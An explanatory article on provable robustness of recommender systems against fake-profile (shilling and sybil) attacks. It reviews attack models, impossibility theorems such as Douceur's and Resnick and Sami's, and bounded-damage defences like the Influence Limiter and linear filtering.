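# Can a defence be proved robust against every attack on a learning system?

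## What a proof of robustness has to show

A learning system is a program whose outputs depend on data it has received. Examples include spam filters, image classifiers and the recommenders of online shops. Many of these systems take their data from strangers, and a stranger with something to gain can supply false data to change the output. For more than twenty years, engineers have built defences mostly by studying known attacks and blocking them, and new attacks have often got past them. A system is robust if its outputs stay sound, or nearly so, under manipulation. A mathematical proof of robustness is attractive because it would also cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Whether such a proof is possible depends a good deal on what it is supposed to prove.

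### Fake profiles in a recommender

Collaborative filtering recommends items to a user based on other users' ratings. The common nearest-neighbour version finds the few users whose past ratings are most similar to that user's and predicts that the user will like what these neighbours liked. It does not check that the neighbours are real people. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Yan and Van Roy, 2018) lists Amazon, Netflix and YouTube among the companies that have used such algorithms.

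An attacker can therefore register false accounts and choose the ratings each one gives. Researchers call this a profile injection attack or a shilling attack, and they call each false identity a sybil. A push attack tries to get an item recommended more often, and a nuke attack tries to keep it out of recommendations. The motive is often money. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) mentions a side market around the article-sharing site Digg, where people could pay to have their articles rated highly.

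The table below shows part of a small example of a push attack from *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* (Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, 2005). Ratings run from 0 to 1. Alice has not yet rated Book 6, and its author, Eve, has added fake profiles. The last column gives the correlation between each profile and Alice's, where 1 means the two sets of ratings rise and fall together exactly.

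| | Book 1 | Book 2 | Book 3 | Book 4 | Book 5 | Book 6 | Similarity to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | ? | |
| User 2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | – | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| User 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | 0.0 | 0.97 |
| User 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.87 |
| Fake 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Fake 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | 1.0 | 0.97 |

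Without the fakes, Alice's nearest neighbour is User 3, who hated Eve's book, so the predicted rating is 0.0. Adding the fakes makes Fake 1 her nearest neighbour and raises the prediction to 1.0. With three neighbours instead of one, the fakes still raise the average for Book 6 from 0.13 (Users 2, 3 and 4) to 0.67 (both fakes and User 3).

Eve needed to know a lot because her profiles copy real ones, and Burke and colleagues doubt that a real attacker could be so accurate. The standard attack types require less knowledge. In a random attack, the fake profiles give the target an extreme rating and rate other items at random. In an average attack, those other ratings lie near each item's mean. In a bandwagon attack, the fake profiles rate the target alongside a few very popular items, which many genuine users will also have rated. A segment attack tries to put the target ahead of its competitors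 for people with one particular taste, such as readers of romance novels.

All of these are forms of poisoning, meaning attacks that add or change training data. The other large family is input attacks, which leave the training data alone and change what the trained system sees. For example, an altered stop sign can make a car's vision system read a speed limit. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks partly by whether they target training or the trained system. Input attacks matter even to someone who only cares about recommenders, because researchers developed some of the main techniques for proving robustness against input attacks and later applied them to poisoning.

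### Budget, damage and knowledge

Nobody can prove that a system is simply "robust". As Burke and colleagues remark, no algorithm defends a server against someone who unplugs it. A claim that one could prove has this form:

*For every attack within budget B, the damage, measured by D, is at most c.*

The attack budget B limits the attacker, for example to a number of fake users or a share of the data. It is part of the threat model, the statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. Resnick and Sami use a definition of this form. Their recommender is (n, c)-robust if no attacker with at most n fake identities can do more than c of immediate damage, summed over all items. The usual definition for input attacks also fits, with a distance as the budget and zero as the permitted damage. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) call a classifier ε-robust at an input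 x if every input within distance ε of x gets the same answer as x.

A product page that shows the mean of its ratings is about the simplest learning system there is. Suppose ratings run from 1 to 5 and a product has 100 honest ratings with a mean of 3.0. Ten fake ratings of 5 raise the mean to 3.18, 100 raise it to 4.0, and 900 raise it to 4.8. Each fake rating differs from 3.0 by at most 2, so m of them move the mean of all 100 + m ratings by at most 2m/(100 + m). This bound holds for every possible choice of fake ratings, including mixtures that no one has tried.

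How reassuring the bound is depends almost entirely on the budget. At ten fakes the damage is at most 0.18 of a star. As m grows without limit, the bound approaches 2 stars, and the attacker can bring the displayed mean as close to 5 as she likes. The unit of the budget matters too. If fakes make up a share r of all the ratings, the shift is at most 2r for any product with an honest mean of 3.0. This bound looks simpler, but an attacker pays per account, and a tenth of the ratings means about two fake accounts on a product with 20 honest ratings and more than 2,000 on a product with 20,000. Yan and Van Roy state their budget as a share, while Resnick and Sami count identities.

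Some budgets do not cover fake profiles. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, limit the attacker in four ways at once: how many training examples she alters, how far she moves their features, how far she moves their labels, and how far she changes the input at test time. The scheme is flexible, but it does not allow her to insert or delete examples. Since a profile injection attack consists entirely of insertions, a guarantee of this kind would have to be reworked before it applied to fake profiles in a recommender.

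The measure of damage can reverse a verdict in the same way. Suppose the shop recommends only products with a mean rating of at least 4.0, and counts only a wrongful recommendation as damage. Then 99 fake five-star ratings do no damage, because they raise the mean only to 3.995, but the hundredth gets the product recommended. A measure that averages over products has a different problem, which is that it can hide a large effect on one of them. Yan and Van Roy bound the average distortion, where distortion is the difference between the system's predictions with and without the attacker's data, and they acknowledge that this protects no single product. If one product in a catalogue of 1,000 shifts by two stars and the rest stay the same, the average distortion is only 0.002, which the shop's owner may accept but the product's vendor will not.

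What the attacker knows makes no difference on the product page, since fives are the best way to push a product whatever the honest ratings are. It matters a great deal for a nearest-neighbour recommender, as Eve's copied profiles show. A proof is stronger if it assumes the attacker knows more, and Yan and Van Roy's bound holds even for manipulators who coordinate and have seen all the honest data. But the same assumption makes an attack experiment less convincing as evidence about real services. *Spattack* (2025) criticises several published attacks on recommenders for assuming access to the complete history of users' interactions.

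### Why the defence has to be useful

So far the claim is too easy to satisfy. If the product page shows 3.0 for every product, whatever the ratings, neither 900 fakes nor nine million can change it, and the damage is zero even under an unlimited budget. Resnick and Sami observe that one could build a perfectly secure recommender by ignoring all the ratings and recommending arbitrarily. Yan and Van Roy make the same point about an algorithm that always predicts a constant. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a classifier with the same loophole, which gives the same answer everywhere and so is guaranteed to be stable at every input, although it is useless.

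A useful proof must therefore concern a non-trivial defence, one that still lets the system learn from honest data. Defences can do this to different degrees. The page could mix 900 imaginary ratings of 3 into every product's mean. Ten fake fives would then shift our product by only 0.02 of a star. But a good product, with 100 honest ratings averaging 4.5, would show as 3.15, and shoppers could hardly tell it from a mediocre one. Resnick and Sami measure this loss as the information from genuine raters that the defence discards, and they prove that no useful recommender can withstand an unlimited number of fake identities.

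The tension arises because ten enthusiastic customers would send the same ten fives as the attacker. If the system receives only the ratings, a rule that ignores the fake ones will also ignore those from real enthusiasts.

### Tests, bounds, certificates and impossibility

Most published defences offer empirical robustness, which is resistance to the attacks that somebody has tried. Suppose the shop discards five-star ratings from accounts less than a week old. In a test with newly created accounts, this stops every fake rating. But an attacker who learns of the rule can wait eight days before posting. This is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence, and the earlier test did not cover it.

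Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that observation can show a system to be insecure but never to be secure, because the absence of a bad outcome may only mean that it has not happened yet. Herley mentions using a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. All of science runs a similar risk when it generalises from finite evidence. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, illustrate this with the old example of swans, in which any number of white ones is compatible with a black one. The problem is worse in security because an attacker deliberately searches for the exception. Brau and colleagues note that the small changes that fool an image classifier take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance, so a long period of ordinary use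 provides little evidence about them.

Testing would prove a defence robust if it covered every possible attack. Ignoring order, there are only 1,001 ways to fill in ten ratings on a five-point scale, and someone who checked them all against the product page would have a proof. But a single profile over 1,000 items, each with one of five ratings or a blank, allows 6 to the power 1,000 possibilities, a 779-digit number that is far too large for exhaustive testing.

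A proved bound replaces checking with an argument. On the product page, m fake ratings added to n honest ones can shift the average rating by at most 4m/(n + m), whatever the honest ratings are, and the owner knows this before any ratings come in.

A certificate is a narrower, computed guarantee that no attack within a stated budget can change one particular output, given one particular dataset. With the shop's threshold of 4.0, a product with 100 ratings and a mean of 3.0 gets a certificate against 99 added ratings. Under the same algorithm, a product with 100 ratings and a mean of 3.9 gets a certificate against only nine. Certificates can guarantee much more than a general bound where the data are favourable, but almost nothing where they are not.

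Certificates also guarantee only that an output is stable, not that it is correct. Suppose the ten fake fives had already arrived when the owner ran the computation. The product would then have 110 ratings with a mean of 3.18, and it would receive a valid certificate against 89 further ratings, with no sign that anything was wrong. Cullen and colleagues raise the same objection to certificates for classifiers, since an input that an attacker has already altered can also be certified. They worry that the word "guaranteed" leads users to drop other precautions.

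A bound shows that some defence limits the damage from every attack within B to at most c, whereas an impossibility proof shows that for every useful defence, some attack within B does more. This is a much stronger claim than that one system fails. The 900 fives on the product page show that the plain mean is a poor choice, but they leave open whether a cleverer defence would work. If B, D, c and the standard of usefulness are all the same, a bound and an impossibility proof cannot both be right. Where the two seem to conflict in the literature, the budgets usually differ. For example, Resnick and Sami give a bound for n fake identities and an impossibility result for unlimited ones in the same short letter.

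A proof holds only within its threat model, so a system with a proof can still be attacked successfully. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel of 8,700 lines, for which researchers wrote 200,000 lines of proof that it keeps secrets confidential. Four years later, the Spectre attack extracted secrets by measuring small differences in execution time, which the proven properties did not cover. The proof about the product page has a similar gap, because it assumes that the attacker only adds ratings. If she instead breaks into ten honest accounts that gave the product a 1 and changes each rating to a 5, the mean rises to 3.4, a shift more than twice as large as the bound allows for ten fake ratings.

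## Impossibility proofs for systems open to fake profiles

Most researchers who study attacks on recommenders do not expect anyone to build a recommender that fake profiles cannot influence at all. Their reasons are mostly informal. A recommender is meant to change its output when users add profiles, so its operator cannot simply require that new profiles have no effect. A single profile also cannot prove an attack, because people are entitled to odd opinions and a taste that looks strange today may become common as new users join. In 2008, many video-game fans gave *Spore* very low ratings on Amazon to protest against its copy protection. They were presumably real people, but a program given only the ratings would have had trouble telling them from one person with many accounts.

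These researchers instead aim to make attacks unprofitable, which they think is the best one can hope for. If an attacker has to keep her profiles few and ordinary-looking to escape detection, each attack gains her less, and at some point the extra sales are no longer worth the effort.

Experience supports this judgement. For example, some detectors caught average attacks because the fake profiles rated randomly chosen films, whereas real people mostly rate popular ones. Researchers then showed that an attacker could choose popular films too, and built another detector to catch that attack. But many broken defences do not prove that the next one will break. That requires a theorem, and the theorems all have premises that a designer may be able to remove.

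### The swap argument

The simplest impossibility proof needs only one book. Suppose 200 accounts have rated it, 100 with a 5 and 100 with a 1, and the shop knows nothing else about them. Here are two ways this could have come about:

- Real readers loved the book, and a rival publisher created the 100 accounts that gave it a 1. The honest mean is 5.
- Real readers hated the book, and its author created the 100 accounts that gave it a 5. The honest mean is 1.

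The shop receives the same 200 ratings in both cases, so any rule it uses must give the same number, x. If readers loved the book, the error is 5 − x, and if they hated it, the error is x − 1. The two errors add up to 4 whatever x is, so at least one of them is 2 stars or more. Showing a 3 makes both errors equal to 2, and no rule can do better. Choosing x at random does not help, because the average errors still add up to 4. A detector that deletes one camp's ratings as fake does worse, because if it is right in one case, it deletes every honest rating in the other and the shop shows a number that is wrong by 4 stars.

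The same argument works for a recommender with many items, except that the attacker must fill in whole profiles, and her profiles in one case must match those of the real readers in the other. This may take a lot of knowledge or luck, but the rating form accepts any profile a real person could enter, and a completely secure system would have to withstand well-informed and lucky attackers too.

Keeping fakes below half of the accounts helps, but it does not restore complete security. For example, a shop might know that exactly 20 of a product's 120 ratings are fake, and the page might show 60 fives and 60 ones. If the fakes are all fives, the honest mean is 2.6. If they are all ones, it is 3.4. Any rule is therefore wrong by at least 0.4 of a star in one of these cases. The plain mean never shifts by more than 0.67 of a star when 20 fakes join 100 honest ratings, so the best achievable guarantee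 against 20 fakes is a maximum error somewhere between 0.4 and 0.67 of a star. Fakes can also easily reach half of the ratings on an obscure product, since a book with twelve honest ratings needs only twelve fakes.

The argument depends on the two cases producing identical data, so any difference between their data breaks it. Suppose the two camps also disagreed about ten other books, and a reader, Alice, has since rated all ten. If one camp predicted her taste every time and the other never did, their records give a recommender a good reason to favour the first camp when it serves Alice. A single reviewer whom Alice knows to be real would also help, as would a check that every account belongs to a different person. Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, compares the usual patchwork of defences with cryptography before it had formal foundations, and proposes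 a reputation system with a strong proved guarantee under very pessimistic assumptions. The swap argument therefore does not rule out strong guarantees for systems that have more information than anonymous ratings.

### Identities without an authority

If every account belonged to a different person, an attacker would at least have to recruit many people. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur studied whether a system can ensure this by itself. He considered peer-to-peer networks, in which computers deal with each other directly and no central authority verifies their identities. Such a network might protect a file by storing copies on three different machines, but this is useless if one attacker is posing as all three.

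Douceur's model favours the defender. Every message arrives, nobody can block anyone else's messages, and all participants can use standard cryptography. This makes the negative results stronger, since a real network is harder to defend. The attacker is limited only by her computing power, storage and bandwidth.

Without an authority, an honest machine can tell two strangers apart directly only by setting them tasks that one machine could not do for both. It might, for example, give each a different puzzle that takes a lot of computing to solve, and accept only answers that arrive within a minute. Douceur proves two limits on such tests.

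An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ participants. A test of resources has to be easy enough for the weakest honest machine to pass, so if that machine is a cheap phone, a server a thousand times as powerful can pass a thousand times.

The other limit, which is worse for the defender, is that an attacker can present as many identities as she likes unless all the tests take place at the same moment. She can use the same machine to solve the puzzle for one identity and then for the next. Ordinary websites have this problem because new users sign up one at a time. Storage tests are a partial exception. They can require a new user to store a large block of data and return pieces of it on request for months, which fills space on the attacker's disk for as long as she wants to keep the identity. But they also fill space on honest users' disks, and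 they work only if they take up most of that space.

Suppose a network also accepts any newcomer that ten existing members vouch for. An attacker with the resources of eleven weak machines can get ten identities past the direct test, and these ten can then vouch for an unlimited number of others. If the honest members test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with one weak machine can gain extra identities. In a network of 10,000 honest machines, she can introduce herself to ten of them under one name, to another ten under a second name, and so on, until she has 1,000 identities, each vouched for by ten honest members.

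Douceur concludes that a network without an authority can keep sybils out only if all participants have nearly the same resources, the whole network tests all identities at the same time, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of faulty machines in the network. The limits are theorems, each proved in a few lines. Douceur's view that no large network can meet the conditions is a practical judgement, though it is hard to see how one would. *A Survey of Recent Advancements in Secure Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2025) still traces the vulnerability of these networks to the lack of admission control and a trusted authority.

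Unlike a peer-to-peer network, an online shop has an owner, who could demand a passport or a payment card from every reviewer. Douceur's result therefore shows that somebody has to check identities and that puzzles at sign-up are no substitute, but not that a shop must put up with sybils. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate these attacks completely, which slightly overstates Douceur's theorem, since meeting the three conditions would also work. The survey also points out that Douceur offers no method for ensuring that each person gets only one certificate. In practice, somebody has to check by hand or in person, and the certifying authority must also find and cancel lost and stolen identities.

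Many systems implicitly rely on an authority. Douceur's example is CFS, a storage network that identified machines partly by their internet addresses, so it relied on the bodies that hand out addresses. A proposed privacy feature in a new version of the internet protocol would have removed much of this protection against fake identities, although nobody designed the feature with CFS in mind.

The key premise is that nobody certifies identities, so an attacker can have as many as her hardware allows. If each identity takes substantial resources to obtain, the attacker has a finite number of them, and a proof can use that number as the limit on her attack. Certification still would not reveal who is honest, since the people who offered to sell favourable ratings on Digg could all have proved their identities with a passport.

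### Reputation rules that treat everyone alike

Suppose anyone can still create new identities freely, but users can say whom they trust. Their answers form a network, with an arrow from each user to everyone she trusts and a number on each arrow showing how much she trusts them. A reputation rule uses this network to give each user a score. PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages by the links between them, is a well-known example.

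A rule is symmetric if it ignores names, so that two users who trade places in the network also trade scores. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that no symmetric rule is sybilproof, except useless ones such as a rule that gives everybody the same score. Under any other symmetric rule, some user in some network can gain by creating sybils.

An attacker can defeat a symmetric rule by copying the network. Suppose there are 1,000 users, with Bob ranked at the top and Eve near the bottom. Eve creates 1,000 sybils and gives them the same arrows among themselves as the real users have. One of the sybils now occupies the same position in the copy as Bob does in the original. A symmetric rule scores users only by their position, so it must give both the same score. Eve now controls an account that ranks level with Bob, even though no honest user has ever trusted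 it. This is the swap argument again, with two networks in place of two camps of readers.

Eve doesn't need to copy 1,000 users. Loiseau (2016) gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric rule is sybilproof even if an attacker can add only one extra node. This version appears in *Network Economics*, lecture slides based largely on a textbook chapter by Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2007), *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*.

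Symmetry is also the premise that a designer can drop. Suppose the scores are for Alice's use, and the rule starts from Alice as the one user it trusts. Copying the network no longer helps Eve, because the rule doesn't trust the copy of Alice and no trust flows from the real network into the fake one. One rule of this kind uses maximum flow. It treats each arrow as a pipe whose width is the amount of trust, and a user's score is the most that could flow from Alice to that user through all the pipes. If the pipes from honest users to Eve can carry 3 units in total, none of her accounts can score more than 3. She can create a thousand sybils and connect them with pipes as wide as she likes, but anything that reaches them must first pass through the pipes from honest users.

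Loiseau calls a rule value-sybilproof if sybils cannot raise the attacker's score, and rank-sybilproof if they cannot help her overtake anyone. Maximum flow is value-sybilproof but not rank-sybilproof. Suppose Bob's score is 4, with 1 unit coming directly from Alice, the trusted user, and 3 through Eve, whose own score is 3. If Eve withdraws her trust in Bob, his score falls to 1 while hers stays at 3, so she overtakes him. PathRank, which gives users higher scores the shorter their shortest path of trust from Alice, is sybilproof in both senses. Anyone whose shortest path runs through Eve is already further from Alice than Eve is, so Eve cannot overtake anyone by cutting that path.

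Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, describe maximum flow as sybilproof in both rank and value. The disagreement seems to come from the threat model. Their attacker can add sybils and links but cannot delete an existing link to an honest user, as Eve did with her link to Bob.

Their main complaint about Cheng and Friedman's definitions, that they consider only one account at a time, is more serious for recommenders. Under maximum flow, each of Eve's thousand sybils can have a score of 3, for a total of 3,000, because the rule calculates each score separately and reuses the same 3 units. In a file-sharing network where a good score entitles a user to downloads, Eve could collect a thousand users' worth of downloads for one user's worth of uploads. In a recommender, the sybils would cast a thousand votes. A rule can prevent this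 by calculating the flow for all the votes at once, so that Eve's accounts share 3 votes however many there are. A trusted user can therefore help limit sybils, but a proof that no single account gains is not enough if the accounts can combine their scores.

The same research includes an impossibility theorem that turned out to be too strong. Stannat and colleagues re-examined a 2011 theorem by Seuken and Parkes about systems in which users do work for each other. According to the theorem, sybil attacks with an unlimited return on the attacker's effort are unavoidable under any scoring rule that meets three reasonable conditions: it gives some credit for work that reaches the scorer through a chain of other users, it ignores users with no connections, and it ignores names. But the proof counted the attacker's costs as zero, even though the attacker had done some honest work before the attack.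 Once Stannat and colleagues defined cost and profit precisely, the theorem no longer held, and Seuken and Parkes agreed. Stannat and colleagues then proved new impossibility results from stronger conditions. Designers therefore have good reason to read the definitions in such a theorem before giving up on a design.

In a recommender, the natural trusted user is the person getting the recommendation. Alice may not know any of the other raters, but she has no reason to lie to her own recommender about which books she liked, so her ratings can serve as the standard for judging everyone else's.

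### What a robust recommender has to discard

Resnick and Sami start from the idea that each time Alice rates a book, the recommender can check which earlier ratings had moved its prediction closer to her opinion and which had moved it further away. It can then give raters with good records more influence on what it recommends to her. The share of raters who are honest does not matter, so an attacker gains nothing merely by outnumbering them.

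In (n, c)-robustness, n is the number of fake identities and c is the cap on total immediate damage. Damage means additional error in the predictions for Alice. If a completely wrong prediction counts as 1, c = 1 allows the attacker to make one prediction completely wrong, or a hundred predictions worse by 0.01 each. "Immediate" means that the measure covers only the prediction that a rating changes directly, not any later confusion the rating causes.

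Fake accounts can have good records too, if only by luck. As a simplified example, suppose Alice likes half of the books she reads, and an honest expert always predicts correctly whether she will like one. Eve has 1,000 fake accounts that guess by tossing a coin. Each has a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of being right about k books in a row. After ten books, about one of them will still have a perfect record, which will look just like the expert's.

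Suppose the recommender ignores every account until it has been right k times in a row and then follows it completely. Eve runs n fake accounts, and each one that gets through promotes a different bad book, causing 1 unit of damage. Each account has a 1/2ᵏ chance of getting through, so the expected damage is n/2ᵏ. To keep that at or below c, k must be at least log₂(n/c). For c = 1, this is about 10 ratings against a thousand fake accounts and 20 against a million.

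The recommender also ignores the expert during this waiting period, because it cannot yet distinguish her from a lucky guesser. Each of her ratings answers an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, so it carries one bit of information, or about 0.69 nats (the natural-logarithm unit). Ten ignored ratings carry about 6.9 nats, which is about ln(1,000), and twenty carry about 13.8, which is about ln(1,000,000). The recommender therefore discards about ln(n/c) nats of information.

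The example uses one crude rule, but Resnick and Sami (2008) proved in *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems* that no cleverer rule can avoid the loss. In the worst case, any (n, c)-robust recommender must discard an amount of information from each genuine rater that is at least a fixed multiple of log(n/c). The attack in their proof is even simpler than Eve's, because the fake accounts only guess at random. Following random guesses makes predictions worse on average than having no advice, so a robust recommender has to limit the influence of accounts that supply them. But no test can reliably distinguish an informed rater from a random one until it has seen a large number of ratings, so the recommender must often limit the informed rater's influence too.

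Real raters do not predict Alice perfectly, so the waiting period is longer for them. To let through no more than about c of n guessers, a recommender has to wait until a rater's record is n/c times as likely to come from an informed person as from coin flips. Each rating from a less accurate person adds less evidence. The table gives rough figures for c = 1, again for a reader who likes half of the books.

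| How often the honest rater is right | Information per rating | Ratings needed against 1,000 fakes | Ratings needed against 1,000,000 fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.693 | 10 | 20 |
| 80% | 0.193 | 36 | 72 |
| 60% | 0.020 | 343 | 686 |

The total information lost is about the same in each row, but the number of ratings differs greatly. In MovieLens 100K, a film dataset often used to test recommenders, 943 users gave an average of 106 ratings each. A rater there who is right 60% of the time would typically stop long before reaching 343, and only items that Alice also rates count towards the record. Resnick and Sami suggest pooling evidence from several users as further work, but doing this safely is not simple because some of those users may be the attacker's accounts.

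Still, the information lost grows only logarithmically with n. Each doubling of n adds just one bit, and protecting against a million fake accounts loses only twice as much information as protecting against a thousand. Accepting more damage reduces the loss. With c = 10 and a thousand fakes, it falls from 6.9 to 4.6. The loss is also a fixed amount per rater rather than a share of everything she contributes, so it hardly affects someone who rates thousands of books but may prevent someone who rates a dozen and leaves from ever influencing anyone. Resnick and Sami's own algorithm, the Influence Limiter, loses no more than this order of information, so their lower bound cannot be far from the true minimum.

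A system can't safely trust newcomers at first and punish those who turn out to be bad when users can freely open new accounts. A user with a bad reputation can drop the account and open another, which Friedman and colleagues call whitewashing. If a new account has any appreciable influence, an attacker can use it once, discard the account and repeat. New accounts therefore have to start with almost no influence, although this is less kind to honest newcomers.

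The result for unlimited sybils follows directly. If a recommender keeps the damage within a fixed limit c no matter how many fake identities the attacker has, it is (n, c)-robust for every n. It must therefore discard an amount of information from a genuine rater that is at least of the order of log(n/c) for every n. This amount grows without limit as n increases, so it eventually exceeds what any real person could contribute. In the worst case, the recommender has to ignore genuine raters altogether and make arbitrary recommendations.

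This last proof works only if identities are free, because otherwise n cannot grow without limit. If each account costs a dollar and the attacker has $10,000, n is at most 10,000, and with c = 1 the logarithm is only 9.2.

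## Proofs that limit the total damage fake profiles can do

A recommender can cap the total harm from an attacker with a limited number of identities and still learn from honest raters. Three teams proved results of this kind between 2007 and 2009. Their formulas are surprisingly similar, but each team defined harm differently, so an attack that one proof rules out can be possible under another.

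### The Influence Limiter

Resnick and Sami presented the Influence Limiter in 2007, a year before they proved that every robust recommender has to discard information. The algorithm runs on top of an ordinary recommender and limits how far each rating can move the predictions for a given user. It borrows from prediction markets, where traders make money if their trades move the price towards the true outcome and lose money if they move it away.

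Suppose the recommender predicts on a scale from 0 to 1 how much Alice will like a book. Other people's ratings arrive one after another, and each can move the prediction. Once Alice has rated the book herself, each rater's reputation rises by the amount they brought the prediction closer to her rating, or falls by the amount they moved it further away.

Reputation in turn limits influence. Every account starts with a reputation of c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the system must withstand and c is the total damage it can tolerate. In a simple version of the rule, an account with reputation R can move the prediction only a fraction R of the distance its rating would otherwise move it, or the full distance once R reaches 1. A full move makes a prediction worse by at most 1, so the account's next rating can do at most R of harm, and its reputation can never fall below zero. Because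 reputation starts at c/n, rises with help and falls with harm, the account's harm can exceed its help by at most c/n. Eve's n accounts together can therefore do at most c of net damage. This argument assumes that books are handled one at a time. If Eve could use the same reputation on fifty books before Alice had rated any of them, she could do the harm it allows on all fifty.

With c = 1 and n = 1,000, each of Eve's accounts starts with a reputation of 0.001. If all of them immediately praise a book that Alice will dislike, they raise the prediction from 0.5 to about 0.82. This does 0.32 of damage, and their combined reputation falls from 1 to 0.68. Eve can repeat the attack on other books, but each attempt does less damage and the total never passes 1.

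She could instead build up an account by rating honestly. Each time the account correctly moves a prediction of 0.5, its reputation grows by half, so after 18 such ratings it has full influence and can badly distort one prediction. But by then it has improved Alice's predictions by almost as much as it can now harm them. A thousand accounts can't all earn full influence by praising the same good books, because a prediction of 0.5 has only 0.5 of error to remove and the accounts have to share the credit for removing it.

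An honest expert also needs 18 ratings to reach full influence. If nobody else rates the books, Alice's predictions over that period contain about 7.5 units more error than if the recommender had trusted the expert from the start. To withstand a million fake accounts, the starting reputation has to be a thousand times smaller, so the expert needs 35 ratings and the extra error rises to about 16. Resnick and Sami prove that the loss is at most on the order of log(n/c), which matches their lower bound apart from a constant factor. A fixed cap on every account's influence would also limit damage, but it would hold back a rater with a thousand good ratings as much as a newcomer.

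The guarantee's main gap is that it counts only the immediate effect of each rating. Suppose one of Eve's accounts already has full influence, and a new novel comes out that everyone, including Alice, will love. Eve praises it first, which raises the prediction from 0.5 to 1 and gives her a credit of 0.5. She then uses up that credit by praising an obscure bad book. The algorithm records no net damage. But a trusted honest rater would have praised the novel an hour later anyway, so Eve's first rating barely helped Alice, while the second did harm. Eve can repeat this with each new popular novel.

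Resnick and Sami also note that most recommenders use well-known algorithms, so an attacker can work out how a rating today will change predictions after other people's ratings come in. They leave a defence against such delayed effects to future work.

### Linear filtering

Yan and Van Roy avoid the problem of timing by comparing the system's predictions with those it would have made without the fake profiles. Their theorem covers recommenders that use a set of profiles to assign a probability to every possible complete list of ratings. Such a recommender predicts Alice's next rating from these probabilities and the ratings she has given so far.

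The recommender is linear if combining two sets of profiles simply averages their probabilities, weighted by the number of profiles in each. If a share r of the profiles is fake, then for every list of ratings x:

*P(x | all profiles) = (1 − r) × P(x | honest profiles) + r × P(x | fake profiles)*

Kernel density estimation is one way to build a linear recommender. It turns each profile into a probability distribution that peaks at the profile's ratings, so a profile with a 5 for some film makes a 5 most probable, a 4 somewhat less so, and a 1 very unlikely. The recommender then averages these distributions. A fake profile adds its own distribution to the average but doesn't change those of the honest profiles. Yan and Van Roy show that every linear recommender works this way.

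The system can learn from its mistakes because Alice's ratings shift the weight between the two parts of the mixture. Suppose 99% of the profiles are fake, so the odds start at 99 to 1 against the honest part. If each of Alice's next four ratings is four times as probable under the honest part as under the fake part, the odds change by a factor of 256, to about 2.6 to 1 in favour of the honest part.

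To measure the remaining effect of the fakes, Yan and Van Roy use Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities q is from another set p. It is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all possible outcomes, and it is zero when the two agree. For example, if the honest profiles give an 80% chance that Alice likes a film and the fakes lower this to 60%, the divergence is 0.09. KL distortion is the average divergence over the first n products that Alice rates. The theorem is:

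*KL distortion ≤ (1/n) × ln(1/(1 − r))*

The proof starts from the fact that the mixture contains the honest probabilities with weight 1 − r. The probability of any list of ratings under the honest profiles is therefore at most 1/(1 − r) times its probability under the mixture. The divergence between the two distributions over complete lists is an average of the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, so it is at most ln(1/(1 − r)). This divergence also equals the sum of the expected divergences for the individual ratings. None of these can be negative, so the first n add up to at most ln(1/(1 − r)), and dividing by n gives the theorem. The proof uses only the share of fake profiles, not their content, so the bound covers every attack, even one planned with knowledge of the algorithm and the order in which Alice will rate.

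A more familiar measure is root-mean-square (RMS) distortion, which is in the same units as the ratings. For ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, it is at most the square root of half the KL distortion. The table shows how many ratings Alice must have given for the bound to guarantee an RMS distortion of no more than about 0.05, or a fifth of a star on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Share of fake profiles | Ratings needed from Alice |
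|---|---|
| 10% | 21 |
| 30% | 71 |
| 50% | 139 |
| 90% | 461 |
| 99% | 921 |

If users rate items only as liked or disliked, a distortion of 0.05 means a system that would otherwise be right 80% of the time is still right at least 75% of the time. Staying within that limit requires only a modest number of ratings per user when 10% of profiles are fake, but at 50% the average MovieLens user, with 106 ratings, would already have too few.

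A recommender that always gives the same probabilities is linear too, so the usefulness of the predictions depends on the choice of kernel.

The theorem limits only the average distortion, so it still allows a large distortion in the prediction for a single book. Suppose every honest reader dislikes Eve's book, and each honest profile has one fake copy, identical except that it likes her book. Alice's ratings of other books can't help the system tell the copies from the originals, because they agree on all of those books. Without the fakes, the system would put the chance that Alice likes Eve's book near zero. With them, it puts the chance at 50%, however many books she has rated. With nine fake copies of each honest profile, it puts the chance at 90%. Yan and Van Roy chose an average because they wanted to describe the effect of many manipulators with different targets, and they doubt that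 any system could keep the worst distortion small under all attacks. Protecting one user's list requires a different kind of proof, such as a certificate.

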